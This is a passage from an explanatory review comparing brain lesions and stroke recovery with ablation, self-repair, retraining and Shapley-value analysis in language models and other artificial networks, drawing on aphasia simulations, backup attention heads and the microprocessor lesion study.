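The samples behind these figures include people without aphasia and undamaged models, so the percentages are not symptom rates for aphasia or damage alone. Some of the difference comes from how the models generate text. Roll and colleagues had them choose the most likely next token every time, which encourages loops. Each word a model generates also becomes part of its input, so one bad word can lead to many more.

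Symptoms also combined differently in the models than in people. In a smaller set of texts that speech-language pathologists had marked, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in people, and only three did in models. Fifty of the 306 human texts fitted the template for a classical aphasia syndrome, but none of the 255 model texts did. Yifan Wang and colleagues, among others, had reported that damaged language models can reproduce recognised types of aphasia. Roll and colleagues also found that some kinds of damage resembled certain types more than others, but these resemblances were much smaller than the models' differences from patients.

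Roll and colleagues conclude that aphasia syndromes probably depend on how the human brain learns and processes language, rather than arising in every damaged language system. That is plausible, but the kind of damage may explain part of the difference. A stroke destroys neighbouring tissue that shares a blood supply, often affecting several language functions at once, and this alone could make symptoms occur together. Roll and colleagues damaged only one matrix at a time. The patients' brains had also had time to respond to the stroke, while the models were tested immediately after the damage.

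In the models, damage to the MLP led to somewhat more vague, formulaic and off-topic answers, while damage to attention had more effect on fluency and speech sounds. The difference was consistent but small. At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of answers after MLP damage and in 56.8% after attention damage.

The depth of the damage mattered more. Grammar problems peaked when Roll and colleagues damaged the earliest layers, several problems with meaning peaked with damage in the first half of the model, and problems with fluency and speech sounds peaked with damage about 60% of the way through. Damage beyond about 70% of the depth had almost no effect on any symptom. Roll and colleagues infer that the most essential processing happens in a model's early layers.

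### Matching the naming errors of 278 patients

In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the errors of individual patients. They used LLaVA 1.6, which combines an image encoder with a 40-layer, 13-billion-parameter language model. They left the image encoder intact, since many people with aphasia recognise an object but can't name it.

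Patients and model took the Philadelphia Naming Test, which asks for the names of 175 drawings. Apart from correct answers, there are six kinds of response. For a picture of a butterfly, they could be:

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Semantic error, related in meaning | moth |
| Formal error, a real word that sounds similar | buttercup |
| Mixed error, similar in both ways | dragonfly |
| Unrelated word | table |
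| Neologism, an invented word | flitterfly |
| No response | Silence, or a description instead of a name |

To damage the model, Yang and colleagues added noise to the weights of one layer:

w′ = w × (1 + ε)

Here w is a weight and ε is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. They varied the layer, the share of its units affected (10 to 100%) and σ (1.1 to 2.0), which gave 4,000 configurations. They ran each with 50 random draws. The noise is severe under this formula because a weight changes sign whenever ε falls below −1. About 18% of the affected weights change sign when σ is 1.1, and about 31% when σ is 2.0.

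For each patient, Yang and colleagues looked for a run in which the number of responses of each kind was close to the patient's. How many patients they could match depends on how one counts:

| Run used for the comparison | At least 6 of 7 categories match | All 7 match |
|---|---|---|
| Best of all 200,000 runs | 97.8% | 79.5% |
| Best run for each random draw, averaged over draws | 90.9% | 65.9% |
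| Median result of the patient's chosen configuration | 55.8% | 37.4% |

The paper's main result, 97.8%, reflects how well the best of very many runs can fit a patient. Once Yang and colleagues had chosen a layer, share and σ for each patient, a typical draw of the noise matched at least six categories for only 55.8% of patients. A single configuration chosen at random did so for 13.4%.

The criterion for a match was also generous. Yang and colleagues reasonably based it on how much people's scores vary when they take the test twice, but for neologisms this allowed a difference of about 23 responses. Patients produced 14 neologisms on average, so a model that produced none would still match the average patient in that category.

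To check whether the matches were more than chance overlap, the paper compared five randomly chosen runs with five artificial error profiles. At least one of the five real runs matched six categories for 34.9% of patients, compared with 25.8% for the artificial profiles. The real runs had no advantage for matches in five categories. The meaning of the difference at six categories is unclear because the paper describes the artificial profiles inconsistently. According to the main text, the profiles removed the correlations between error types, but according to the supplement, they preserved them.

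The model produced too few formal errors, which are real words that merely sound similar to the target. When Yang and colleagues damaged the most susceptible layer at medium extent, these errors made up at most about 8% of its responses on average, compared with about 38% in patients whose main error was formal. Yang and colleagues explain that the model rarely makes such errors because it does not organise its vocabulary by sound.

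### Inferring the damage from the errors

Different damage can lead to the same errors. Yang and colleagues give two configurations for each of six patients, and both fit at least six categories. One patient's errors matched those of both a model with weak noise in 10% of layer 10 and one with stronger noise in 30% of layer 34. A good match therefore does not show which layer performs the function that the patient has lost.

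In a follow-up, *Recovering Lesion Parameters from Aphasic Picture Naming Error Profiles*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to infer the damage from the errors. It identified the exact damaged layer in 14.8% of cases, compared with 2.5% by chance, and came within five layers in 77.6%. When they applied the inferred damage to a fresh copy of the model, the errors closely matched the originals in 81.4% of cases. Identifying the exact layer made no detectable difference to how often the errors matched.

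The amount of damage mattered more than its location. In another run of the test, the inferred damage reproduced the errors in 79.9% of cases. Replacing the inferred layer with a random one lowered this to 62.8%. Keeping the inferred layer but using the average amount of damage for every case lowered it to 42.4%.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the layers are functionally redundant, though they add that their method may also make layers hard to tell apart. Similar errors don't show that the layers are redundant. If three people pass a message along a line, any of them can garble it in much the same way, but that doesn't mean one could do another's job. To establish redundancy, the researchers would need to knock out several layers together.

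The same problem affects attempts to relate a model's damage to places in the brain. In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) project the errors of a damaged LLaVA model onto human lesions. This may show which strokes are associated with similar errors, but it can't show that the damaged layer does the same work as the brain area.

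### Which pictures are hard

A model can make as many errors as patients do without failing on the same pictures. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the two picture by picture, using data from 88 patients. It splits invented words into those that sound like the target and those that don't, for a total of eight categories.

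They expected the model to match patients on errors in choosing a word by its meaning, but not on formal errors or invented words unlike the target. They thought both of these require a stage that assembles speech sounds, which the model lacks. As expected, rank correlations between model and patients were 0.50 for correct answers and 0.32 to 0.44 for five other categories, but only 0.11 for formal errors and 0.08 for invented words unlike the target.

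Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that people choose a word and assemble its sounds in separate stages. But invented words that sound like the target also matched, with a correlation of 0.35, even though the usual theory assigns them to the sound stage. The researchers had made no prediction about these errors, and they suggest that patients and the model fail on the same difficult words for different reasons.

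When Yang and colleagues damaged layer 19, the correlation for formal errors reached 0.27. In four smaller models, they count correlations of 0.21 to 0.27 for correct answers as agreement with patients. Picking the best of 40 layers favours a high value, but the model still agrees with patients on formal errors more than the overall figure suggests. For invented words unlike the target, patients may simply not produce them on the same pictures each time. The near-perfect reliability that Yang and colleagues report can't rule this out, because it comes from repeated runs of the model.

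Excluding failures to respond, the patients' most common type of error on a picture never matched the model's. The similarity between the patients and the model is mostly in how the pictures ranked in difficulty.

### Damage without relearning or a measure of self-repair

None of these studies measured how later layers responded to the damage. The symptoms in Roll and colleagues' study and the naming errors in Yang and colleagues' are total effects, recorded only at the output, so damaging a layer that does little looks the same as damaging one whose loss the model repaired. The output is also a coarse measure, because the right word's logit can drop a lot without changing the model's answer, as long as that word remains the most likely.

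This matters most for the late layers. Roll and colleagues found almost no symptoms after damage there, and LLaVA named 71.9% of the pictures correctly on average with noise in its last layer, compared with 20.2% with noise in its first. But few layers are left after the late ones to compensate for damage, so a lack of errors there is more likely to mean that the right word already had a large lead over other words. Measuring direct effects would help decide between these explanations.

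Roll and colleagues came closest to testing compensation when they moved to a 7-billion-parameter model. Damage to a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, and damage to pairs of components produced very few, but symptoms returned when they damaged several layers together. Setting a quarter of the weights in one type of MLP matrix to zero produced repetition loops in 41% of answers, compared with 2% for one type of attention matrix. Single knockouts had not revealed the importance of these MLP matrices, either because later layers repaired the loss or because many layers do overlapping work.

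The comparison with patients has the opposite problem, because the patients have had time to recover. For the 278 people in the first LLaVA study, an average of almost four years had passed since the stroke. Their errors reflect what the stroke destroyed, any lasting diaschisis, and whatever they relearned. The same damaged model could match both a patient who recovered well from a large lesion and one who recovered poorly from a smaller lesion, because the match is based on how they name pictures now. It doesn't measure how much of the language system each patient lost.

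In the picture-by-picture study, Yang and colleagues tested whether a patient's improvement corresponds to a reduction in the model's noise. They followed 68 patients over at least four sessions and compared the change in each patient's accuracy with the change in the best-fitting noise level. The correlation was −0.22 and not statistically significant (p = 0.067). They conclude that their method captures a patient's current ability but not recovery. The result is too uncertain to rule out a link, since the correlation was in the expected direction and the patients' accuracy changed only modestly. The therapies may also have obscured a link, because one targeted speech sounds and the other meaning.

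## What the cases share and where they differ

The patients in the aphasia studies had years to recover, while researchers tested the language models immediately after damaging them. The table compares the main cases of compensation by speed, the role of learning, the parts involved, the possible reason for the spare capacity, and how a knockout could mislead researchers.

| Part knocked out | How fast compensation comes | Is anything learned? | What carries it | Why the capacity may exist | How the knockout misleads |
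|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers in GPT-2 small | Same forward pass | No | Backup heads, and negative heads that suppress less | By-product of training, perhaps helped by dropout | The heads look dispensable |
| Attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model | Same forward pass | No | A later attention layer and late MLPs | By-product, or parts that break during training | The layer looks less important |
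| Small clusters in monkey MT | Tenths of a second | Unlikely within a trial | Unknown, perhaps the rest of MT | Many neurons respond to the same motion | Long trials hide the deficit |
| One side of mouse premotor cortex | Before the movement | No | The other hemisphere | Two linked modules | Each side looks dispensable |
| Monkey LIP | A few hundred trials | Possibly | Unknown | Similar neurons elsewhere | Session averages hide the deficit |
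| Nif in zebra finches | One to two days | Probably not | HVC, which readjusts | Neurons rebalance their inputs | Early tests overstate Nif's role |
| Monkey frontal eye field or superior colliculus | After a delay | Unknown | The surviving structure | Parallel routes to the brainstem | Late tests hide the lost part's role |
| Language areas, by stroke | Days to years | Partly | Disputed | Overlapping networks, spare capacity | Early tests overstate, late tests understate |
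| Neurons in a model that is then retrained | A few passes through the training data | Yes | Remaining neurons | Neurons with related functions | Late tests hide the loss |

In animals, the direction of the error often depends on when the experimenter tests. With a language model, the experimenter can't test before self-repair occurs, because it happens in the same forward pass that produces the result.

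### The fastest compensation

Self-repair changes no weights and needs no feedback about errors. The closest biological cases are therefore the monkeys that compensated for a suppressed MT cluster within a single trial and the mice whose undisturbed hemisphere restored a movement plan. The monkeys that lost LIP are a weaker match because they had hundreds of rewarded trials to adjust.

An experiment on the hippocampus looks even more like the discovery of the backup heads. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* (Denny, Lebois and Ramirez, 2017) describes how researchers labelled about 6% of the main neurons in CA1, a part of the hippocampus. These neurons had been active in a place where the animals received cocaine. When the researchers silenced them with light, other CA1 neurons that had been quiet became active.

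However, the newly active neurons formed a different map of the place, and the animals later lost their preference for it. The CA1 neurons therefore resemble backup heads in timing but not in function, since backup heads supply the same name as the heads they replace.

In a model's forward pass, only components after the ablated one can respond, and the ablated component keeps the value the experimenter gave it. The mouse brain is wired differently, and the undisturbed hemisphere could correct the disturbed one. Brains also carry changes over from one trial to the next, while a model with fixed weights compensates no better when it runs the same text again.

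### Downstream breakage and diaschisis

The closest counterpart to diaschisis is what Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage. A later layer may work badly, even though its weights are intact, when it receives activations that never occur in normal use, much as an intact brain area works badly without its usual input.

A brain can readjust after a lesion, as the songbird brain area HVC seems to do when it loses input from Nif. A frozen model's weights don't change after an ablation, so waiting before testing it makes no difference. A lesion mainly removes input, whereas an ablation can also feed misleading values to later components (spoofing).

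Breakage and repair also happen together in a language model, which makes them hard to separate. Suppose an ablated head normally adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit. Backup heads restore 0.4, but other components work worse and take away 0.3. The logit falls by 0.4, so the usual formula gives a self-repair of −0.4 − (−0.5) = 0.1. That result looks like slight repair, although there was substantial repair and almost as much breakage. In a brain, the two are partly separated in time, because diaschisis can fade before relearning has gone far.

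A knockout can even improve performance. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026), removing selected attention heads from the small model SmolLM3 raised its arithmetic accuracy from 70.4% to 83.5% on questions not used to select the heads. Magnetic stimulation of the frontal eye field likewise made healthy people better at holding back eye movements. Neither result shows that the affected part is harmful in general. The heads may help with other tasks, and the SmolLM3 study does not establish why removing them helped with arithmetic.

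### Training a model after the damage

Researchers have to train a damaged model further to imitate recovery through practice. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) did this with small transformers that label names of people, places and organisations in a text. They ranked the neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, then set the weights of the top half to zero.

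In DistilBERT, a model with 66 million parameters, this almost destroyed the ability to label names. The F1 score, which combines how many names the model finds with how many of its labels are right, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two passes through the training data, it was back at 0.915. The last layer originally had the largest share of neurons selective for place names, but after retraining an earlier layer did.

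The neurons that came to respond to place names tended to have responded to related words before. For example, one neuron that had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" later responded to "Maltese" and "Malaysian" too. Lo and colleagues suggest that such neurons were primed for relearning, but warn that the link is uncertain. Such a link would fit Makin and Krakauer's view that recovery in the brain strengthens existing abilities.

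Lo and colleagues' results are weaker evidence that a concept disappeared and then returned. Removing the place-name neurons lowered the F1 score for place names by 94.9%, but the score for all names fell by 96%, so the damage was hardly specific to places. In DistilGPT2, removing a random half of the neurons did more harm than removing the half most selective for place names. They say they expected this because random neurons probably don't capture the concepts that matter most, but if so, removing those neurons should do less harm. Retraining may have repaired general damage to the model as well as teaching it place names again.

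*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a clearer case of such general repair. Unlearning means training a model to lose particular knowledge, such as facts useful for making weapons. One unlearning method had left the model Zephyr-7B-β close to guessing even on general questions. Further training raised its accuracy on the targeted questions by 17 percentage points, but its general accuracy rose more, from 26% to 55%. The study concludes that the training partly repaired a collapsed model rather than restoring the targeted knowledge. This resembles the end of diaschisis, except that the model needed training to recover.

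In other cases the targeted knowledge seems to have survived. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that it returned fully after training on a few samples of the forgotten material or related material, but not after training on unrelated material. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, concludes that current methods tend to suppress knowledge rather than erase it. But unlearning adjusts weights without removing part of the network, so it is less like a lesion than pruning is.

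In *Bridging Brains and Models*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment closer to rehabilitation after a stroke. They used OLMoE, a model that has 64 small networks called experts in each layer and uses eight of them for each token. They randomized the weights of either the experts that mattered most for grammar or those that mattered most for meaning. They then froze the damaged experts and trained the intact ones on everyday dialogues.

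| Test | Intact | Damaged | After dialogue training | After training on the test's own kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the grammatical sentence of two | 75.4% | 57.4% | 65.4% | 98.9% |
| Judging similarity of meaning (correlation with people's ratings) | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

Dialogue training restored about 44% of the loss in grammar and 25% of the loss in meaning, so the paper's overall claim of more than 40% recovery holds only for grammar. The scores in the last column exceed those of the intact model, which had received no such training. They therefore show that the damaged model could learn the test, but not that it had regained what it lost. Therapists face the same problem when patients improve on practised exercises but not in conversation.

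The parts that support recovery seem to vary between models, as they may between patients. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) removed whole layers from small language models and compared two kinds of retraining, one that changed only the last three layers and one that made limited adjustments in all of them. In pilot runs, retraining the last layers worked slightly better for a Llama model, while adjusting all layers worked better for Qwen, SmolLM2 and OLMo. The two methods were almost equal for Llama in a further comparison, and the better method also depended on the ability tested. But the experimenters chose which weights could change, so the results show where recovery is possible, not where it would occur if every weight could change.

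If the original parts survive, they may resume their original function. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) trained GPT-2 small to give wrong answers in the name task. When the wrong answer was always the repeated name, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −11.06 after five passes through the data. When they retrained the model on correct sentences, the original name movers copied the right name again, more strongly than before. No heads were removed in this experiment. Together with Lo and colleagues' result, it suggests that retraining reuses the old parts where possible and otherwise recruits others, which is also a common view of recovery after small and large strokes.

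Brains respond to damage in ways that a pruned model does not. Balbinot and Schuch (2019), in *Compensatory Relearning Following Stroke*, argue from studies of rodents that recovery relies on much the same mechanisms as ordinary motor learning. They also describe how a stroke triggers the release of proteins that promote growth around the dead tissue, where nerve fibres then form new connections. The injury thus changes the brain's capacity to learn. A pruned model does not change until someone trains it, and ordinary training adjusts the weights without growing new connections.

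### Why there is spare capacity

Neurons fire unreliably and sometimes die, so natural selection could have favoured circuits that tolerate these failures. Balbinot and Schuch describe the cortex as built with redundancy, which lets spared regions compensate for a lesion. But a feature that helps after an injury need not have evolved for that purpose. Two hemispheres are useful for controlling two sides of the body, and the brain may keep spare language capacity for difficult sentences. Development may also leave several areas with overlapping abilities.

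Ordinary training does not ablate a language model, except when dropout disables parts of it at random. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models repaired themselves intentionally. They became more cautious when they found that normalisation accounts for part of the effect, and they now think many cases could be side effects of pushing a model into states that never occur in normal use. The main alternative explanation, McGrath and colleagues' "natural dropout", is still a conjecture.

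Chhabra and colleagues' results fit the idea that self-repair is a by-product. When they trained GPT-2 small on correct sentences from the name task, without ablating any heads, backup head 10.10 began to act as a regular name mover. The negative heads also became stronger, although they lower the right answer's logit. Training for the task alone can therefore strengthen heads involved in self-repair. That doesn't necessarily make the model more robust, since ablating the original groups of heads changed the logit difference more after this training than before.

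Further training can also reduce redundancy. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) followed two heads in Pythia-14M that help disambiguate words. Early in training, ablating both heads did much more damage than ablating either alone. By the end, ablating one of them did nearly as much damage as ablating both. This loss of overlap is some evidence that training doesn't generally favour backups, but it comes from a single pair of heads in a very small model.

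Larger models may have more redundancy, at least for some abilities. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ablated the five strongest induction heads in several models and measured how much of the benefit of seeing a repeated sequence each model lost. The loss ranged from 63.7% to 3.6%, and was smallest in GPT-2 large. This result and Rushing and Nanda's informal observation that models don't repair the loss of induction heads seem to conflict, but they could both be right if other heads were already doing the same work and didn't change after the ablation. In Pythia-2.8B, ablating a group of 443 of the 1,024 heads removed 97.1% of the benefit.

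Researchers have not found a backup for every ability. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit that each of four models uses to represent whether something is alive, then searched the rest of the model for a replacement. It found no strong, compact backup in any of them. The search used the same method that had located the original circuit, so it could have missed a backup spread thinly over many components.

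### How far the analogy goes

The strongest reason to borrow from neuroscience is that neuroscientists have already made many of the mistakes that interpretability researchers now risk. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) notes that both fields try to explain a complex system by intervening on its parts. Researchers in both fields also tend to mistake finding a part that affects behaviour for explaining how the behaviour comes about. Neuroscientists knew which brain circuits were involved in speech long before they could explain well what each one did. Interpretability researchers located factual knowledge in the middle MLP layers of language models, but they could not reliably use this finding to choose where to intervene to edit a fact.

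Such lessons can be useful even if brains and models compensate by entirely different mechanisms. In studies that Denny and colleagues review, silencing the dentate gyrus, another part of the hippocampus, impaired the formation of memories but not their recall. Silencing only the 6 to 9% of its cells that had been active during learning impaired both, which revealed a role in recall that the broader silencing had missed. Denny and colleagues conclude that an area is dispensable only under a given set of conditions. Likewise, GPT-2 small can largely do without its name movers only while the outputs of other heads can change in response.

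A shared mechanism is much harder to argue for. Vilas and colleagues distinguish what a system does from the steps it takes to do it, and point out that different procedures can produce the same ability. Even within one model, erasure and takeover can look identical in a knockout, so similar outcomes in a brain and a model are weak evidence of the same process. Part of self-repair also comes just from the arithmetic of a shared divisor. Vilas and colleagues concede that ideas about evolution and the limits on biological learning do not transfer easily to artificial systems.

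The case for a shared mechanism would be stronger if both systems showed the same detailed response to damage. In language models, many compensating units change almost in proportion to the signal they lose. Neuroscientists could silence a brain area by different amounts and test whether connected areas also respond almost proportionally before learning or homeostatic changes set in. A proportional response would make the analogy more plausible, but many circuits could produce one, so researchers would still have to trace the connections responsible.

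## How to infer function when the system compensates

An invented system with two parts, A and B, shows how different knockouts can give different answers that are all correct. The system's score on a task depends on which parts are present.

| Parts present | Score |
|---|---|
| A and B | 10 |
| A only | 10 |
| B only | 7 |
| Neither | 0 |

Removing A lowers the score from 10 to 7, removing B leaves it at 10, and removing both lowers it to 0. The losses from the single removals add up to only 3 of the 10 points lost when both parts are removed. An experimenter who removed only one part at a time might wrongly conclude that A matters a little, B doesn't matter, and some other part produces most of the score.

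The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, divides a system's total performance score among its parts. The experimenter adds the parts one at a time in every possible order, records how much adding each part raises the score, and averages that part's results over all the orders.

| Order | Rise when A joins | Rise when B joins |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 10 − 0 = 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| B first, then A | 10 − 7 = 3 | 7 − 0 = 7 |
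| Average | 6.5 | 3.5 |

The useful number depends on the question. An engineer who wants to know what happens if A fails needs the 3, and one who wants to delete B to save space needs the 0. The loss of 10 when both are removed shows that the system needs at least one of them to do the task. The Shapley values, 6.5 for A and 3.5 for B, divide the credit between them. A's 6.5 is the average of what it contributes without B (10) and with B (3), so removing A never causes a loss of exactly 6.5.

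These four scores aren't enough to determine how the parts work, because two quite different systems could produce them. In one, B is inactive while A supplies 10, and switches on to supply 7 when A is gone. In the other, A always supplies 10 and B always supplies 7, but the score can't go above 10. B responds to the loss of A only in the first system.

An experimenter can distinguish the two systems by recording B after removing A. B's output rises from 0 to 7 in the first system and stays at 7 in the second. The experimenter can also freeze B at its normal output before removing A. The first system's output then falls by 10, because B can't compensate, while the second's still falls by 3.

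### A part that only supplies a constant signal

Suppose the system also has a part T, which always gives the same output. A and B need this signal to work, but it carries no information about the task. Setting T to zero stops both A and B and lowers performance by 10. Setting T to its average has no effect, because T always outputs that value. An experimenter who used only zero ablation would rank T above A and B, and might conclude that T does the task.

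Removing parts in every combination does not correct this mistake. Shapley values average each part's contribution over the six orders in which the three parts can be added. If removing a part means setting it to zero, the values are 37/6 ≈ 6.2 for T, 16/6 ≈ 2.7 for A and 7/6 ≈ 1.2 for B. If removing T means setting it to its average instead, its value is 0, and the values for A and B return to 6.5 and 3.5.

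Zeroing T correctly shows that the system fails without T's signal. The result is misleading only about which components perform the task. In Quintana and colleagues' terms, T is permissive, while A and B are instructive.

Nobody can set a brain area to its average output, but an experimenter can test whether the brain learns to do without that area's signal. Quintana and colleagues tested this in mice that had to detect faint patterns, using light to silence the primary visual cortex (V1) in three stages. They first silenced V1 on a third of the trials, and the mice did much worse on those trials. They then silenced it throughout every session for six days. By the first day, the mice did about as well as they had without the light. Finally, the researchers returned to silencing V1 on a third of the trials.

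If V1 only supplied a background signal, as T does, the areas that depend on it should have adjusted by the last stage, and brief silencing should no longer have caused a deficit. But the deficit returned on the first day. Quintana and colleagues conclude that V1 is instructive and that mice use it by default but can manage without it.

The mice started each fully silenced session with about the same hit rate as at the end of the previous session. If the other areas had adjusted during each session and reverted overnight, when V1 was working normally, the mice should have started badly.

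The light reduced V1's firing by only 76% in the recordings, so the mice may have learned to use the remaining signal when it was always weak, and failed again when weak and normal signals alternated. If so, V1 would still be instructive, but the recovery during silencing would not show that another area had taken over.

### A microprocessor with one transistor disabled

The invented system is easy to check because we already know how it works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a real system that engineers understand completely, the processor of an early Atari games console. They simulated the state of every transistor and treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

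"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" forced each of about 3,500 transistors in a simulated chip permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether the chip could still produce the first image of each of three video games.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

No transistor is specialised for a game. Each belongs to a small circuit with a simple job, such as adding two binary digits, and disabling the transistor stops any game that needs that circuit to start. By the usual logic of lesion studies, though, some of the 186 would be classed as Donkey Kong transistors and others as Space Invaders transistors. Jonas and Kording call this result "grossly misleading" and doubt that it would hold for other games.

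This error arises because a game is the wrong unit for describing what a transistor does. It has little to do with compensation, since the simulated chip can't relearn or rewire itself. Joint knockouts would not solve this, because one couldn't tell from a list of failed games that the missing circuit was an adder. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would be more informative if the chip repeated a single operation. Interpretability researchers try something similar when they study a narrow task such as choosing between two names.

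The list of critical transistors may also depend on whether they are forced on or off. Forcing a transistor on changes little if it is normally on most of the time, so forcing the same transistors off might have stopped different games.

### Double dissociations without separate modules

Neuropsychologists use double dissociations to guard against some of these errors, and often take them as evidence that the brain has a separate module for each task. In *Double dissociation without modularity*, Plaut (1995) produced a double dissociation in a network without such modules.

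Plaut's network pronounces written words by way of their meaning. Its feed-forward connections lead from spelling to meaning, and its recurrent connections let the units for meaning influence one another. The network used both sets of connections to read both concrete and abstract words, but damage to the feed-forward connections mainly impaired abstract words, and damage to the recurrent ones mainly impaired concrete words. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that Plaut represented concrete words with more features of meaning than abstract ones, so concrete words made better use of the recurrent connections and depended less on the feed-forward ones.

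The effects also varied between lesions of equal size. Random damage to either set of connections sometimes impaired concrete words more and sometimes abstract words more. Plaut therefore warns against drawing conclusions from single patients. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* makes a similar point with a network that has only one route from input to output. The network's performance after damage followed a bell curve, and the apparent double dissociations came from its two ends. If researchers examine enough patients and report only the most striking ones, they could find such dissociations by chance.

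In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria defends a version of the traditional inference. He and Nick Chater had found that damage to a network without modules produces a dissociation in only one direction, because words that follow a regular pattern survive damage better than exceptions. Their conclusion applies to networks large enough that single units don't act as modules. Bullinaria considers Plaut's result compatible with theirs and thinks the disagreement is mostly about terminology. Plaut's two sets of connections could be called modules, but it would be a mistake to call them modules for abstract and concrete words.

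Bullinaria also describes a double dissociation that requires only one shared resource. Suppose performance on task 1 stays high after mild damage and collapses after heavy damage, while performance on task 2 declines slowly from the start. A patient with mild damage will do better on task 1 than on task 2, and a patient with heavy damage will do better on task 2 than on task 1. But the patient with heavy damage will do worse than the other patient on both tasks. Researchers can exclude this explanation by requiring that each patient outperform the other on one of the tasks.

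Chater concludes that double dissociation is not a reliable general principle for discovering the structure of the mind, and that researchers have to judge each case together with other evidence. Judging a case is easier with networks than with patients, because an experimenter can repeat a lesion thousands of times and report the whole distribution of effects.

### Shapley values for larger systems

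Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003), in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, questioned whether single lesions are enough to localize function even in simple neuronal systems. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, presented multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, which extends the calculation for A and B to any number of parts. They applied it to a model of a neural system and to data from experiments that temporarily deactivated brain areas.

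Write v(S) for the score when only the parts in the set S are working. When part i joins them, the score changes by

Δ_i(S) = v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

and the Shapley value of part i is the average of these changes over all orders in which n parts can join:

γ_i = (1/n!) Σ_R Δ_i(S_i(R))

Here R is one order, S_i(R) is the set of parts that come before i in that order, and n! is the number of orders. Two interchangeable parts have the same value, and a part that never changes the score has a value of zero. The values add up to the intact system's score minus the score when every part is missing.

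Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared Shapley value analysis with single knockouts in a network they had evolved to play Space Invaders. The network had 19 neurons and 51 connections and scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for people. They removed each neuron and each connection alone, then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders. This took about 70,000 different combinations of lesions, and the network played 16 games with each.

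In the single knockouts, removing neuron 0 with all its connections had little effect, yet cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than any other single lesion. In the Shapley analysis, both the neuron and this self-connection ranked highest. An input to neuron 0 had a large negative value, although removing that input alone had made little difference.

Neuron 0 makes the agent do nothing. The input excites the neuron, and the self-connection inhibits it. Without the self-connection, neuron 0 becomes so active that the agent does nothing too often and gets shot. If the input is missing as well, neuron 0 stays quiet and the agent plays normally.

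A simplified version with invented scores shows where the negative value comes from. Suppose the agent scores 0 when the input is present without the self-connection, and 10 otherwise. Adding the input first lowers the score from 10 to 0, and adding it second changes nothing, so its Shapley value, the average of the two changes, is −5. Adding the self-connection first changes nothing, and adding it second raises the score from 0 to 10, so its value is +5.

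A similar phenomenon in neuroscience is the Sprague effect, first described in cats, in which a second lesion partly or completely reverses the deficit caused by the first. One theory is that the first lesion allows a competing area to inhibit an intact one too strongly, and the second lesion removes that inhibition. Fakhar and Hilgetag show that a simple inhibitory circuit is enough to produce such a reversal in a fixed network, though this doesn't establish that the same mechanism operates in cats.

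Fakhar and Hilgetag treat the single-knockout ranking as biased. For the input and the self-connection, the Shapley analysis did reveal an interaction that single knockouts missed. But the agent plays about as well without neuron 0, so the single knockout correctly shows that the network doesn't need that neuron when the other parts are intact. The neuron's high Shapley value mostly reflects what happens when other parts are missing too.

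A single value per part also does not show which parts interact. To measure interaction, Fakhar and Hilgetag took the value of a pair treated as one part and subtracted the value of each member when the other was missing. For A and B this gives 10 − 10 − 7 = −7, and a negative result means the two overlap. For the simplified input and self-connection it gives 0 − (−10) − 0 = +10, so the pair is worth more than its members separately.

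The main practical obstacle is the number of combinations to test, which is 2ⁿ for n parts. Nineteen neurons have 524,288 combinations, 51 connections have more than 2 × 10¹⁵, and the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³. Random sampling makes the problem manageable in a small model. Removing the 144 heads one after another in 1,000 random orders would take about 144,000 runs for each prompt.

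Sampling helps much less in brains, where Fakhar and Hilgetag consider it infeasible to lesion every combination of regions. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* applies the analysis to stroke patients, dividing the brain into 16 regions. Even 16 regions give 65,536 combinations of damaged and intact regions, and researchers can study only those that strokes happen to cause. Strokes often damage neighbouring regions together, which makes their separate contributions hard to estimate.

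Shapley values also give much weight to badly damaged systems. When parts are added in random order, on average half of the other parts are still missing when a given part joins. A language model without half of its heads may process text in ways that never occur in normal use, and those runs count as much as runs of a nearly intact model. Fakhar and Hilgetag add that a Shapley value does not reveal what a part computes, and they recommend using it to choose which parts to study in more detail.

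### Joint and graded knockouts

A joint knockout of a few parts takes less work than a full Shapley analysis, but the experimenter has to know which parts to combine. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads and 487,344 groups of three. CoAx narrows the search by starting from heads already known to be important. A joint knockout also needs a control of equal size, such as Kousar and Zia's shuffled disturbances.

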